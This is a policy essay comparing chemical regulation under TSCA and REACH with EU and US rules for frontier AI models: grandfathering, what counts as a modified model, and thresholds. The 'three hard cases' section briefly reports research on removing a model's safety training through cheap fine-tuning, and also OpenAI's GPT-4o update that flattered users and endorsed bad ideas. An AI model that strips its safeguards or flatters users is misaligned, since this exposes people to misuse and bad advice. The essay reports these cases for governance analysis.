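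Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They think a simple version of approval would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons. The product is hard to define because a developer can keep changing a model and customers can build on it. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the worst harms. Some risks could spread from one system or user to others, unlike the side effects of a pill. And many parties help build and deploy a model, so no single applicant controls everything that matters.

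Defenders of approval can answer some of these objections. Chemical regulators also oversee products that pass through many hands, and they put the main duty on the manufacturer or importer and lesser duties on companies further down the chain. Uncertainty about the probability of a disaster does not justify selling the product in the meantime, and a check before release is more valuable if the harm can spread. It is harder to settle what counts as the product, and an approval is of little use if nobody can say which later versions it covers. Uncertain probabilities also remain a problem once a regulator has to say yes or no. A drug agency can set a standard based on whether patients recover in a trial, but nobody has agreed on a measurement for deciding whether the risk that a model will help cause a catastrophe is low enough to approve it.

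Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better evaluation methods before they consider requiring approval. That order is reasonable, and REACH offers a model for the early stage because it requires companies to supply specified evidence before they sell a chemical, without requiring them to prove that it is safe. But the EPA's experience with existing chemicals shows the risk of stopping there. A regulator may be unable to use the evidence it receives if it still has to prove its case against each product.

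## Products already on sale when the law arrives

The EPA's burden of proof did the most damage with chemicals already on sale when TSCA took effect, because there were so many of them. Taking every existing product off the market until it was tested would shut down whole industries, so legislators usually give these products easier terms. Lawyers call this grandfathering, after clauses that southern US states adopted around 1900 to exempt white men from literacy tests if their grandfathers had been entitled to vote.

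Laws can give old products easier terms in several ways. Under a permanent exemption, an old product never has to meet the new duties. A phase-in gives it extra time to meet them. Other exemptions last only until someone changes the product. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, power plants that predated the standards of the 1970s had to meet them only if the owners substantially altered the plants, and many owners kept old plants running for decades.

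The original TSCA permanently exempted existing chemicals from notification, except where the EPA required companies to notify it before a significant new use. By 2006, according to GAO, the agency had done so for 173 existing chemicals. Companies could put the rest into new products without telling the government.

### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when the EPA began its reviews under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1979. *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black, 2005) quotes David Bennett, lead analyst of a GAO review of the act, as saying that these chemicals "were just accepted as being okay to be in commerce" without any risk analysis by the EPA.

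The exemption mattered more because the EPA reviewed few of the listed chemicals afterwards. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in fifteen years the EPA had received test results for 22 chemicals and assessed the results for 13. On average, 7.7 years passed between a recommendation to test a chemical and the end of the evaluation. The EPA concluded that three of the chemicals were dangerous but restricted none of them because it did not consider the risks significant or unreasonable, though it had no criteria for judging either. GAO blamed many of the delays on poor management, so the wording of the statute explains only part of the failure.

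By 2005, according to a later GAO review, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, partly because each requirement took years of rulemaking. Even at 200 chemicals in 26 years, or about 7.7 a year, testing all 62,000 would take about 8,000 years.

The calculation is a little unfair because many of the chemicals were probably harmless or no longer in production, and a sensible regulator would not test them all. But companies made or imported about 2,800 chemicals in quantities of at least a million pounds a year, and testing those alone would have taken about 360 years at the same pace. The EPA eventually asked companies to supply data on these chemicals voluntarily.

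Restrictions were even rarer. The EPA had restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals by 2005, and the count was still five when GAO testified again in 2013. Counting all five overstates what the agency achieved with its general powers, because Congress had written the ban on PCBs into the act itself, as EPA's *Regulation of Chemicals under Section 6(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains, and the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the asbestos ban.

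The EPA tried to speed up before Congress changed the law. From 2009 it required companies to test 34 more chemicals, and in 2012 it chose 83 existing chemicals for risk assessment and started on seven. GAO estimated that the agency would need at least ten years to finish the 83 at its pace in 2013.

### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress first made the EPA find out what was on the market. The inventory had grown for forty years, and nobody knew how many of the chemicals on it were still in use. The EPA asked companies which ones they had made, imported or processed in the ten years before the reform, and received more than 90,000 responses. EPA (2019) reported that 40,655 of the 86,228 listed chemicals, or 47 percent, were in commerce. The number of active chemicals had risen to 42,578 by August 2025, according to EPA's *Now Available* (2025). The exercise needed no toxicology and cut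 the list by about half, and the agency could have done it decades earlier.

Progress on the remaining half has been slow. EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, updated on October 22, 2026, lists 38 existing chemicals that the agency has taken up since the reform:

| Furthest stage reached | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Final rule restricting the chemical | 5 |
| Proposed rule | 3 |
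| Final risk evaluation, no rule proposed yet | 14 |
| Draft risk evaluation | 10 |
| Scope or priority designation only | 6 |

That makes 22 completed evaluations in ten years, or about one for every 1,900 active chemicals. Congress did not intend the EPA to evaluate all of them, and the agency can set low-priority chemicals aside. At the minimum pace Congress set, with twenty chemicals under evaluation at a time and about three years for each, evaluating the whole active list would take about 6,400 years.

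The EPA has also missed the deadlines for the chemicals it did choose. It began 22 evaluations in December 2019 and finished the first in September 2024. Ten were still unfinished in late October 2026, and a court-approved settlement requires the EPA to complete them by December 31. For one of the ten, the flame retardant triphenyl phosphate, the agency had published only an evaluation plan, dated August 2020.

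An evaluation does not itself restrict a chemical. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within a year and finish it within two. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, counted fourteen chemicals for which the agency still had to propose a rule. One is HBCD, a group of flame retardants that the EPA finished evaluating in September 2020.

All five final rules have been challenged in court. The Fifth Circuit vacated the methylene chloride rule in September, and the EPA told courts it intended to amend two others, on the solvents perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. The September ruling probably means that each future rule will take more work, because the court required "substantial evidence", which Bergeson describes as a stricter standard than the one for most agency decisions.

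A shortage of staff is part of the explanation. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2019) reported that in 2018 the EPA told 28 of the roughly 30 people in its main toxicity-assessment programme to spend a quarter to half of their time on TSCA. The 2016 reform also required the agency to decide on every new chemical, so the same experts had to review both old and new chemicals. The EPA has also hardly used its new power to order tests without first making a rule. According to Beveridge & Diamond, it had issued no orders since October 2024 and was unlikely to issue more before 2027.

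The EPA moved faster where Congress had already made most of the decision. The 2016 law directed it to reduce exposure to certain chemicals that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things, and did not require a full risk evaluation first. In December 2020 the EPA issued rules on five of these chemicals together, as many as it has regulated through full evaluations in ten years. This route also led to court, where in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a later version of the rule on one of them, the flame retardant decaBDE, because the EPA had not justified leaving some exposures unregulated.

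### Europe before and after REACH

European law used to draw the same line between old and new. From September 1981, companies had to notify the authorities of any new substance and test it once they sold more than ten kilograms a year. The substances already on the market, about 100,000 of them, were exempt. A 1993 regulation tried to fill the gap by requiring companies to hand over the data they already had on high-volume substances. National authorities then assessed the substances that the EU put on priority lists. The lists covered some 140 substances, and the authorities were still working through them when REACH replaced this system in 2007.

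The European failure helps to explain the American one. Europe had no "least burdensome" test and no asbestos judgment to deter its officials, so those cannot be the whole reason for the American backlog. Both systems exempted old chemicals indefinitely and left the authorities to examine them one at a time, so a chemical stayed on sale, with no new testing, until an official reviewed it.

REACH replaced the exemption with deadlines. To get the extra time, companies had to pre-register their substances with ECHA between June and December 2008. The deadline for a pre-registered substance depended on how much of it the company made or imported in a year, with earlier dates for some substances already known to be hazardous. A company that did not pre-register an old substance had to register it before it could go on selling it.

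| Deadline | Old substances that companies had to register | Substances registered for it |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2010 | 1,000 tonnes a year or more; 100 tonnes if very toxic to aquatic life; one tonne if known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | About 4,300 |
| May 31, 2013 | 100 tonnes a year or more | About 2,900 |
| May 31, 2018 | One tonne a year or more | About 11,100 |

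After the last deadline, ECHA held nearly 90,000 registrations from 13,620 companies. These covered 21,551 substances, including new ones. The rest of the original 100,000 were no longer made, fell below one tonne per company, or belonged to an exempt class such as polymers.

REACH therefore produced files on more than a hundred times as many old substances as the earlier programme had prioritised. This comparison overstates REACH's achievement, because public authorities wrote the old assessments, while the companies that sell the substances prepared the new files, many of which had serious gaps. But the deadlines ended the exemption, which forty years of TSCA had not done.

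In the United States, progress depended on the EPA's capacity, and a manufacturer lost nothing by waiting. In Europe, the work was not limited by one agency's capacity because thousands of companies prepared their files at the same time. On a date known for years, a company that had done nothing lost its right to sell.

The phase-in also let companies sell many smaller-volume substances for eleven years without submitting the data. Tonnage is only a rough guide to risk, since a chemical made in huge quantities may never leave a sealed plant, while a few tonnes of another may end up in cosmetics. The early deadlines for hazardous substances only partly corrected this, because they covered substances already known to be hazardous. A company could wait until 2018 to register a carcinogen that had never been tested for causing cancer.

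### Why legislators exempt old products, and what follows

Some reasons for grandfathering are good. Companies built factories under the earlier rules, customers depend on the products, and no authority can review everything in its first year. Politics also matters, because companies can lobby against a bill to protect products they already sell, but not products that nobody has invented yet.

Exempting existing products from testing has the side effect of giving them an advantage over new ones. In the 1990s, a European company with a safer substitute for an old solvent had to pay for tests before selling more than ten kilograms a year, while its competitor could sell thousands of tonnes of the old solvent untested. About 2,700 new substances reached the European market in the twenty years after 1981. The American inventory gained about 20,000 between 1979 and 2006, according to GAO, under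 a law that did not require tests of new chemicals either. Part of the gap exists because the American figure includes polymers and the European one mostly does not. The gap still suggests that strict rules that apply only to new products can discourage their introduction.

Charles Auer, who ran the EPA's chemicals office, made a related point to Black. He put the cost of the data the agency would like at about $250,000 per new chemical, and gave this as a reason not to require tests on new chemicals. The cost is at least as good a reason to require tests on old ones, since stricter requirements for new chemicals put them at a disadvantage. REACH narrowed the gap in requirements by bringing in old substances and raising the threshold for new ones from ten kilograms to one tonne.

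Exempting older AI models is easier to defend than exempting older chemicals when the concern is the catastrophic risks that frontier rules target. Those risks grow with capability, and an old model is usually less capable than its successors, whereas an old chemical is as likely to be dangerous as a new one. However, newer models often have better safeguards against misuse, so an exemption that keeps customers on older models could make misuse more likely.

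### Old models under the AI laws

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on sale when the high-risk rules begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider that placed a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to bring it into line with the act. Models released since August 2, 2025 have had to comply from the start. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules and the cut-off for older high-risk systems, but it left the 2027 date for general-purpose models unchanged.

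The Commission's July 2025 guidelines soften the duty a little. If retraining an old model or recovering missing information about its training data is impossible or disproportionately difficult, the provider does not have to do it, but must disclose and justify the gap. A chemical company can fill a gap in an old dossier by running the experiment now, but a developer that kept poor records of what went into a model in 2023 may be unable to reconstruct them.

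Like the REACH phase-in, Article 111(3) has a fixed end date and spreads the work among providers, but it is cruder in two ways. AI providers get the two years automatically, whereas companies had to put an old substance on ECHA's list to get the later deadline. The AI Act also gives every old model the same deadline regardless of its capabilities, while REACH required companies to register the most hazardous substances eight years before the low-volume ones.

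The American state laws treat old models differently because some of the duties they impose apply to companies rather than to individual models. California's SB 53 requires a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model released before 2026 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it. But the developer's published safety framework covers its work as a whole. From 2027, New York will require a company statement as a condition for operating both old and new models. Duties on companies leave no backlog of products, but they yield little information about any one product.

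### How quickly old products disappear

How long exempt products remain a problem depends on how fast they leave the market. Suppose a law exempts everything on sale on the day it takes effect, and each year a fixed share r of the exempt products still on sale leaves the market. The fraction left after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. After ten years, 82 percent remain if 2 percent leave each year (0.98¹⁰), but only about 0.1 percent remain if half leave each year (0.5¹⁰).

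| Share retiring each year | Left after 2 years | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 96 percent | 94 percent | 82 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 12.5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

At a loss of 2 percent a year, about 51,000 of the 62,000 chemicals of 1979 would have been left after ten years, compared with about 60 at a loss of 50 percent a year. The slower rate is roughly realistic for chemicals. If the chemicals of 1979 survived at the same rate as the inventory as a whole, which is only a guess, 47 percent of them were still in use 37 years later, a loss of about 2 percent a year.

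The 50 percent rate is illustrative, but it is plausible for models that run on their developer's servers. Anthropic offered Claude 2 to developers from July 2023 to July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off in Article 111(3), so the extra time stopped covering the company's main product almost immediately. Some old models last longer than this suggests, because businesses build software around a particular version and customers grow attached to one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, users complained so much that it brought the old model back for subscribers. But a company that pays to run an obsolete model eventually has a reason to stop, unlike a chemical manufacturer with a paid-off plant.

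There are also few enough frontier models for the AI Office to examine them all. Only a few dozen had passed the act's threshold for systemic risk by August 2025, whereas officials could not have examined all 62,000 old chemicals. Smaller general-purpose models are far more numerous, so the argument that officials cannot examine every old product has more force for them.

So hosted frontier models are unlikely to produce a backlog like TSCA's. But fast replacement shortens the time in which a review can do any good. If half of all models were retired each year, one in eight would still be on sale after the three years Congress allows the EPA for an evaluation. At the pace of the EPA's evaluations from December 2019, almost none would be left.

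Relative to how long products stay on sale, the two-year phase-in for AI models in Article 111(3) is much more generous than the one in REACH. If 2 percent of old chemicals left the market each year, about 80 percent would still have been on sale at the last REACH deadline, eleven years after the law took effect. If 50 percent of old models left each year, only a quarter would remain in August 2027. Most of the models covered may be withdrawn without ever having to comply, so for hosted models the provision works more like an exemption than a delay. That may be acceptable, since the old models are also the least capable.

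### Open-weight models

The bottom row of the table covers open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By Meta's own figures, training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the act's threshold for systemic risk. Under Article 111(3), Meta will have to document and evaluate the model by August 2027, but the duty to protect the weights from theft means little because Meta has already published them. If the Commission ordered the model off the market, Meta could take down its own download page but not the copies other people already have.

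Asbestos is the closest parallel. The EPA at first left "legacy uses", such as insulation installed decades ago, out of its asbestos evaluation. Environmental groups objected that the law covers every use, while the agency argued that it had discretion over which uses to include, as GAO reported in 2019. The Ninth Circuit sided with the groups later that year. The EPA finished evaluating legacy uses in November 2024 but missed the December 2025 deadline for proposing a rule. A patients' group sued in April 2026, and the agency now promises a proposal by June 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

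A ban on selling asbestos insulation does not remove what is already in the walls. A rule can still reduce the harm, for instance by requiring owners to find out where the asbestos is and builders to protect themselves before they disturb it, even though neither group made the insulation. Similarly, officials cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, but testing it can show them what help is already available to anyone who wants it. They can then strengthen other defences, such as the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

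Old open models may matter less every year, because a person looking for dangerous help will use the best model available, usually a recent one. This is a good reason to spend more effort on new releases than on Llama 3.1, but old models can still do harm. Since no open model can be withdrawn, rules for later releases can slow the rise in the ability of the best one in circulation but cannot reverse it. Users can also retrain an old model or connect it to new tools, which may give it abilities it lacked on release.

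The date a law starts to apply has permanent effects for open-weight models. A generous phase-in for a hosted model weakens oversight for at most two years, after which the Commission can require changes or have the provider switch the model off. For an open-weight model, the Commission can enforce only the paperwork after those two years. REACH gave the most hazardous existing substances the earliest deadlines. Legislators who followed it would have done the same for the most capable open-weight models, or applied the rules to new ones first.

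## What counts as a new product

Giving old products easier terms than new ones works only if officials can tell the two apart. Products also change after registration, so a law must define which changes require a company to file again. A loose test lets companies alter a product a great deal without telling the authority, while a strict one makes them file again after every trivial adjustment and makes officials read those filings.

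### Substances, forms and polymers

Chemical laws classify products by chemical identity rather than brand name. TSCA goes by molecular identity, so a molecule already on the EPA's inventory is an existing chemical, even for a company that has never made it before. REACH counts the stabilisers and impurities in a substance as part of it, but ECHA's guidance names a substance after its main ingredient if that ingredient makes up at least 80 percent of the weight. Two companies can therefore register the same substance at quite different levels of purity. Sometimes the impurity is the dangerous part, as with the dioxin left as a trace by-product of manufacture in 2,4,5-T, a herbicide used in Agent Orange.

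Particle size matters too, because very fine particles can enter the body in ways that coarser grains of the same material cannot. In 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a listed chemical still counts as an existing chemical if its molecules are the same. The EU also treats the two as one substance, but since 2020 it has required companies to describe their nanoscale forms and supply safety data on them. The European rule is better because it separates whether a product has a new identity from whether the old tests still cover it, two issues that the EPA merged.

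REACH exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, from registration. Companies instead register the monomers, the small molecules they build the polymer from, unless a supplier has already done so. Polymers are exempt partly because there are so many of them and because large molecules generally don't pass easily into living cells. The exemption also rests on the assumption that the finished product is safer than its ingredients, which is often true. Vinyl chloride, for example, causes liver cancer, while the PVC made from it is far less toxic. But the exemption covers PTFE, the non-stick coating on frying pans, which is one of the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS.

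### New uses of known chemicals

A chemical that is harmless in a sealed plant can be dangerous in a spray can. But GAO told the Senate in 2006 that a company generally did not have to amend the volumes and uses in its TSCA notice if its plans changed after the EPA's review.

The act's remedy is the significant new use rule. The EPA names a chemical and a use, after considering the likely volume and how the use would change people's exposure. Any company that wants to make or process the chemical for that use must then notify the EPA and go through a review, much as if the chemical were new. In 2019 the EPA used such a rule to stop companies from reviving abandoned asbestos products without a review.

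By 2006, the EPA had applied such rules to 173 existing chemicals, about 0.3 percent of those on the market in 1979, and to more than 570 new chemicals, equal to about 3 percent of those added to the inventory since then. The tool is slow because the agency has to foresee a use and write a rule about it before anyone starts, and it cannot declare a use "new" once companies have started it. Its strength is that it binds anyone who begins the new use, including a customer who had no part in making the chemical.

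### Predicting from a relative

Read-across fills a gap in the data on one substance with test results from a similar one. The EPA does much the same when it estimates a new chemical's hazards from its structure. EPA officials told GAO that nobody had validated the overall accuracy of the models behind these estimates for regulatory purposes. The officials considered the models good enough for screening and set them to err towards false alarms. Only about a fifth of notices went on to a full review. Under REACH, companies may use read-across in their dossiers if they can justify it, for example by showing that the body breaks both substances down into the same products.

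The solvent n-hexane shows why the justification matters. Pentane has one carbon atom fewer and heptane has one more, and all three evaporate quickly and make people drowsy. But the body turns n-hexane into a compound that damages nerves, and workers who breathed it for months in shoe factories lost feeling and strength in their limbs. A toxicologist who predicted its long-term effects from tests on pentane would have missed the nerve damage. A safe prediction depends on knowing how a substance acts in the body, and that knowledge often comes from the tests that read-across is meant to avoid.

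Companies also rely on similarity when a regulator restricts a chemical, because the easiest replacement is one that does the same job in the same equipment, and it is often a close relative. Manufacturers used bisphenol A (BPA), which has two ring-shaped phenol groups joined through a carbon atom, in hard plastics, in food can linings and as the colour developer in till receipts. Chemists had known since the 1930s that it imitates the hormone oestrogen. Around 2010, after animal studies had linked it to reproductive and developmental harm, Canada and the EU banned it from baby bottles, and many paper makers switched their receipts to bisphenol S (BPS), which has the same two rings joined through a sulphur atom.

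BPS soon turned up in people. *Bisphenol S in Urine from the United States and Seven Asian Countries* (Liao et al., 2012) reported it in 81 percent of 315 samples. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 laboratory studies of BPA's substitutes and found that BPS acted in similar ways to BPA, with about a third of its oestrogen-like potency on average and wide variation between tests. The EU's ban on BPA in receipts, which took effect in January 2020, did not cover BPS. ECHA added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern only in January 2023, for reproductive harm and hormone disruption, the same grounds on which it had listed BPA in 2017.

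Most of this evidence comes from cells and animals, so it supports the claim that BPS shares BPA's hazards better than any estimate of how many people BPS has harmed. But regulators had good reason to suspect BPS from the start, because the resemblance to BPA that made it a convenient substitute would also have justified inferring that it had similar hazards. Even so, the law treated BPS as a separate substance, so BPA's hazards did not count against it. European officials have since begun to assess chemicals in groups, and in 2022 a review of 148 bisphenols recommended restricting more than thirty. A group can include a harmless chemical, but the company that sells it can then test it and argue for an exception.

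### The one-third rule for modified models

A company can modify someone else's AI model in many ways. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* arranges these by depth: writing careful prompts, adjusting settings, connecting the model to a collection of documents, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), and distilling it into a smaller model. Under the AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when.

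Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The threshold is relative because processing the same amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would penalise companies that modify large models.

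Above the threshold, the modifier's documents need to cover only the modification. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks itself. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

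The rule gives odd results for the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modifier would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to reach the threshold. That is more than the 10²⁵ at which the act presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk. If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold for such models is instead a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is therefore almost four times as high for a modifier that knows the original figure as for one that does not.

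Computation is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques applied after the main training. Most of those it examined improved benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The one-third rule is still practical, because a company can check it with arithmetic and it spares the thousands of firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes.

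The rule resembles the polymer exemption, under which a polymer made from registered ingredients does not need its own registration. That exemption is based on the assumption that the product is safer than its ingredients, which is less reliable for models because someone who modifies a model can remove its protections.

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a computation threshold but also checking whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether someone has repurposed it for a high-risk use. These tests would track the danger more closely, but they would require small firms to make a judgement that specialists find difficult.

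### "Similarly safe or safer" models

For models with systemic risk, the voluntary Code of Practice contains a form of read-across. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can compare a model with a "safe reference model" for a given risk. The comparison requires that:

- the new model score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin, on light benchmarks relevant to the risk;
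- the developer foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the developer know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tools or safeguards likely to raise the risk.

If a model passes, its developer doesn't have to use the outside evaluators the Code otherwise calls for. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its risk report. The developer must explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

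This is more careful than chemical read-across in one respect, because the developer has to run at least some tests on the new model. But it is weaker in another, because a toxicologist can often explain why two molecules should behave alike, while nobody can yet do this for two models by reading their parameters. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the benchmarks, which may miss the ability that matters, as a test for drowsiness would miss nerve damage from hexane.

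The choice of reference model is another weakness. A model qualifies if its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office. But a model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. An old model can become the standard of safety partly because it was released first, whereas a chemist would want test results on a reference substance before using it to predict the properties of another.

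The exemption mainly saves the time of qualified outside evaluators, who are scarce, whereas read-across in chemistry avoids animal testing and year-long studies. The exemption makes most sense for a smaller or older model in the same family as one that outsiders have examined thoroughly.

### Three hard cases

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report fine-tuning a model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used one graphics processor and less than $200, and the model's refusal rate fell to about 1 percent on two tests. The original training took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold for becoming a provider is near 3 × 10²³. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, $200 buys at most about 10²⁰ operations. That is less than one two-thousandth of the threshold, so someone who removes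 the safeguards this way does not become a provider.

The Commission partly addresses the risk from small modifications. It makes modifiers responsible for large changes because the original developer could not have foreseen the resulting risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the risk from small ones. The Code accordingly treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model that a signatory must assess, and lists the ease of removing safeguards as a source of risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the Commission suggests that who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. The developer can also refuse the job. If the weights are open, the developer can act on this risk only before release. If the developer ignores the rules or its model falls below the threshold for systemic risk, nobody has to assess the altered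 model.

The read-across test, at least on paper, better handles a model whose refusals have been removed. The missing safeguards are a known difference that raises the risk, so the altered version does not qualify as equivalent to the original. Benchmarks alone would not show this difference, because removing refusals may leave a model's scores on capability tests almost unchanged.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to reverse the update within days. The company said that automated tests and user trials had looked good, that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery before release.

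The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly applies the one-third threshold to other companies and not to the original developer. An update by the original developer therefore never creates a new model, however extensive it is, though the developer must keep its documentation current. California's SB 53 instead requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase.

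The EU approach works if developers must reassess a changed model even when it does not count as new. Signatories of the Code must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially alters a model's capabilities or tendencies, and must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of finalising it. The EU handles nanoscale chemicals similarly, requiring separate data on them although it does not treat them as new substances. The weakness is that the developer decides whether a change is material. A developer that has no test for a change in behaviour, as OpenAI had none for flattery, will not know that it has something to report.

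The Code's six-monthly updates for a developer's most capable models are a useful backstop, but a developer can omit an update if the model has not changed, and whether it has changed is what is in doubt. An independent body could run the same set of tests on a model every month and publish the differences. This would cost little for a hosted model and would not rely on the developer noticing the change.

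**An unchanged model with new tools.** A company might connect a model to a web browser, a payment system or laboratory equipment, or let it work on each problem for much longer. The model's parameters stay the same, so the modification uses no training computation and the one-third rule does not apply. If the original developer makes the change, the Code lists extra tools and more computing power at the time of use as grounds for a new assessment. If a customer adds the tools, the customer may have duties as the provider of an AI system, but the heavier duties apply only to uses that the act classes as high-risk. The original developer must reconsider its assessment if it learns that people are using the model in materially different ways.

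Congress created significant new use rules for this situation. A regulator could name a few connections in advance, such as control of equipment that synthesises DNA, and require notice from anyone who wanted to make them. Like the EPA's rules, these would bind customers as well as the original maker. The regulator would also have to act before a use becomes common, as the EPA does, and this would be harder because AI developers add tools much faster than chemical companies find new markets. The approach is promising for a short list of dangerous connections, but it would not work as a general set of rules for what a model may do.

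### Regulating the developer instead

Because of the trouble with these cases, some people have proposed rules that don't depend on whether a model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier rules should apply to companies rather than models. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

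A new model is hard to define. Requiring a disclosure after every minor adjustment would be unworkable, but any looser definition has to anticipate which technical features will create risk, and these change quickly. One proposal would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models, and on the tests it ran to find them. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a significant added risk of severe harm, whether it called this a new model, an update or a new set of tools.

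Rules for companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a developer may fail to protect a secret training method from spies, or two models may be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become unsafe overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. By contrast, a drug already shipped to pharmacies does not become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later.

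They answer two objections. The first is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. They are more troubled by the second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They concede that company rules might then be inadequate, but think they would still be necessary for the risks that arise first at the largest firms.

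The proposal still has two problems. The duty to disclose a "substantial" gain in capability brings back a disputed threshold, though this one depends on danger rather than on whether a product counts as new. And a company that fine-tunes an open model or learns from a competitor's outputs may build something dangerous for far less than $1 billion. The proposal deals well with a large developer's updates and new tools, but its sample statute would not cover the cheap removal of safeguards.

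Regulating the company instead of the product is more practical for frontier AI than for chemicals. More than 13,000 companies registered substances under REACH, many of them sold the same substances, and a substance can outlast every company that made it. Frontier AI has few developers, and most of them keep control of their models. Open-weight models are the exception, because a company that releases one can close, change its business or stop research, and its reporting duties would end while other people went on using and modifying the model.

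## Testing duties that rise with a threshold

Once a law has defined which products it covers, it has to set how much evidence each one needs. A full set of toxicity tests can cost millions of euros and take years, so few chemicals would reach the market if every one needed the full set. REACH and the AI laws both base duties on a number that a company can look up in its own records, with heavier duties at higher values. For chemicals, the number is the tonnes a company makes or imports in a year. For AI models, it is mainly the amount of computation used in training.

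### The REACH ladder

Article 12 of REACH, headed *Information to be submitted depending on tonnage* (2020), sets the minimum data required for each tonnage band, and each band adds to the requirements of the ones below it.

| Yearly volume per company | Main tests added | Health and environmental effects covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne or more | Irritation, allergy and mutation, mostly without live animals; a single large dose by mouth; harm to water fleas and algae; whether the substance breaks down | 8 |
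| 10 tonnes or more | A 28-day study, usually in rats; a first screen for reproductive harm; more mutation tests; short-term harm to fish | 19 |
| 100 tonnes or more | A 90-day study; harm to the unborn; long-term harm to water life; build-up in fish | 31 |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Harm to the unborn in a second species; a full reproductive study; a cancer study if earlier results point that way | 37 |

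The counts in the last column come from GAO, which calls them high-end estimates. A company can skip a test if it already has the data, can justify a prediction from a similar substance, or can show that the test makes no sense for its product. It must also submit any relevant information it holds, even if its tonnage band does not require it, according to ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017).

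In the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, a company with an old substance must supply the health and environmental tests only if there are already signs of a hazard, such as a computer model's prediction that the substance causes cancer. Otherwise, physical data such as the melting point are enough. This is a milder version of the problem with the original TSCA, under which the EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could order a test.

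From 10 tonnes a company must also write a chemical safety report. In it, the company assesses the hazards to people and the environment and, if the substance is hazardous, estimates the exposure in each use and explains how to keep it safe. The regulation asked the European Commission to review whether to extend this duty to smaller quantities, but no major changes to REACH were expected soon when The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) appeared in August.

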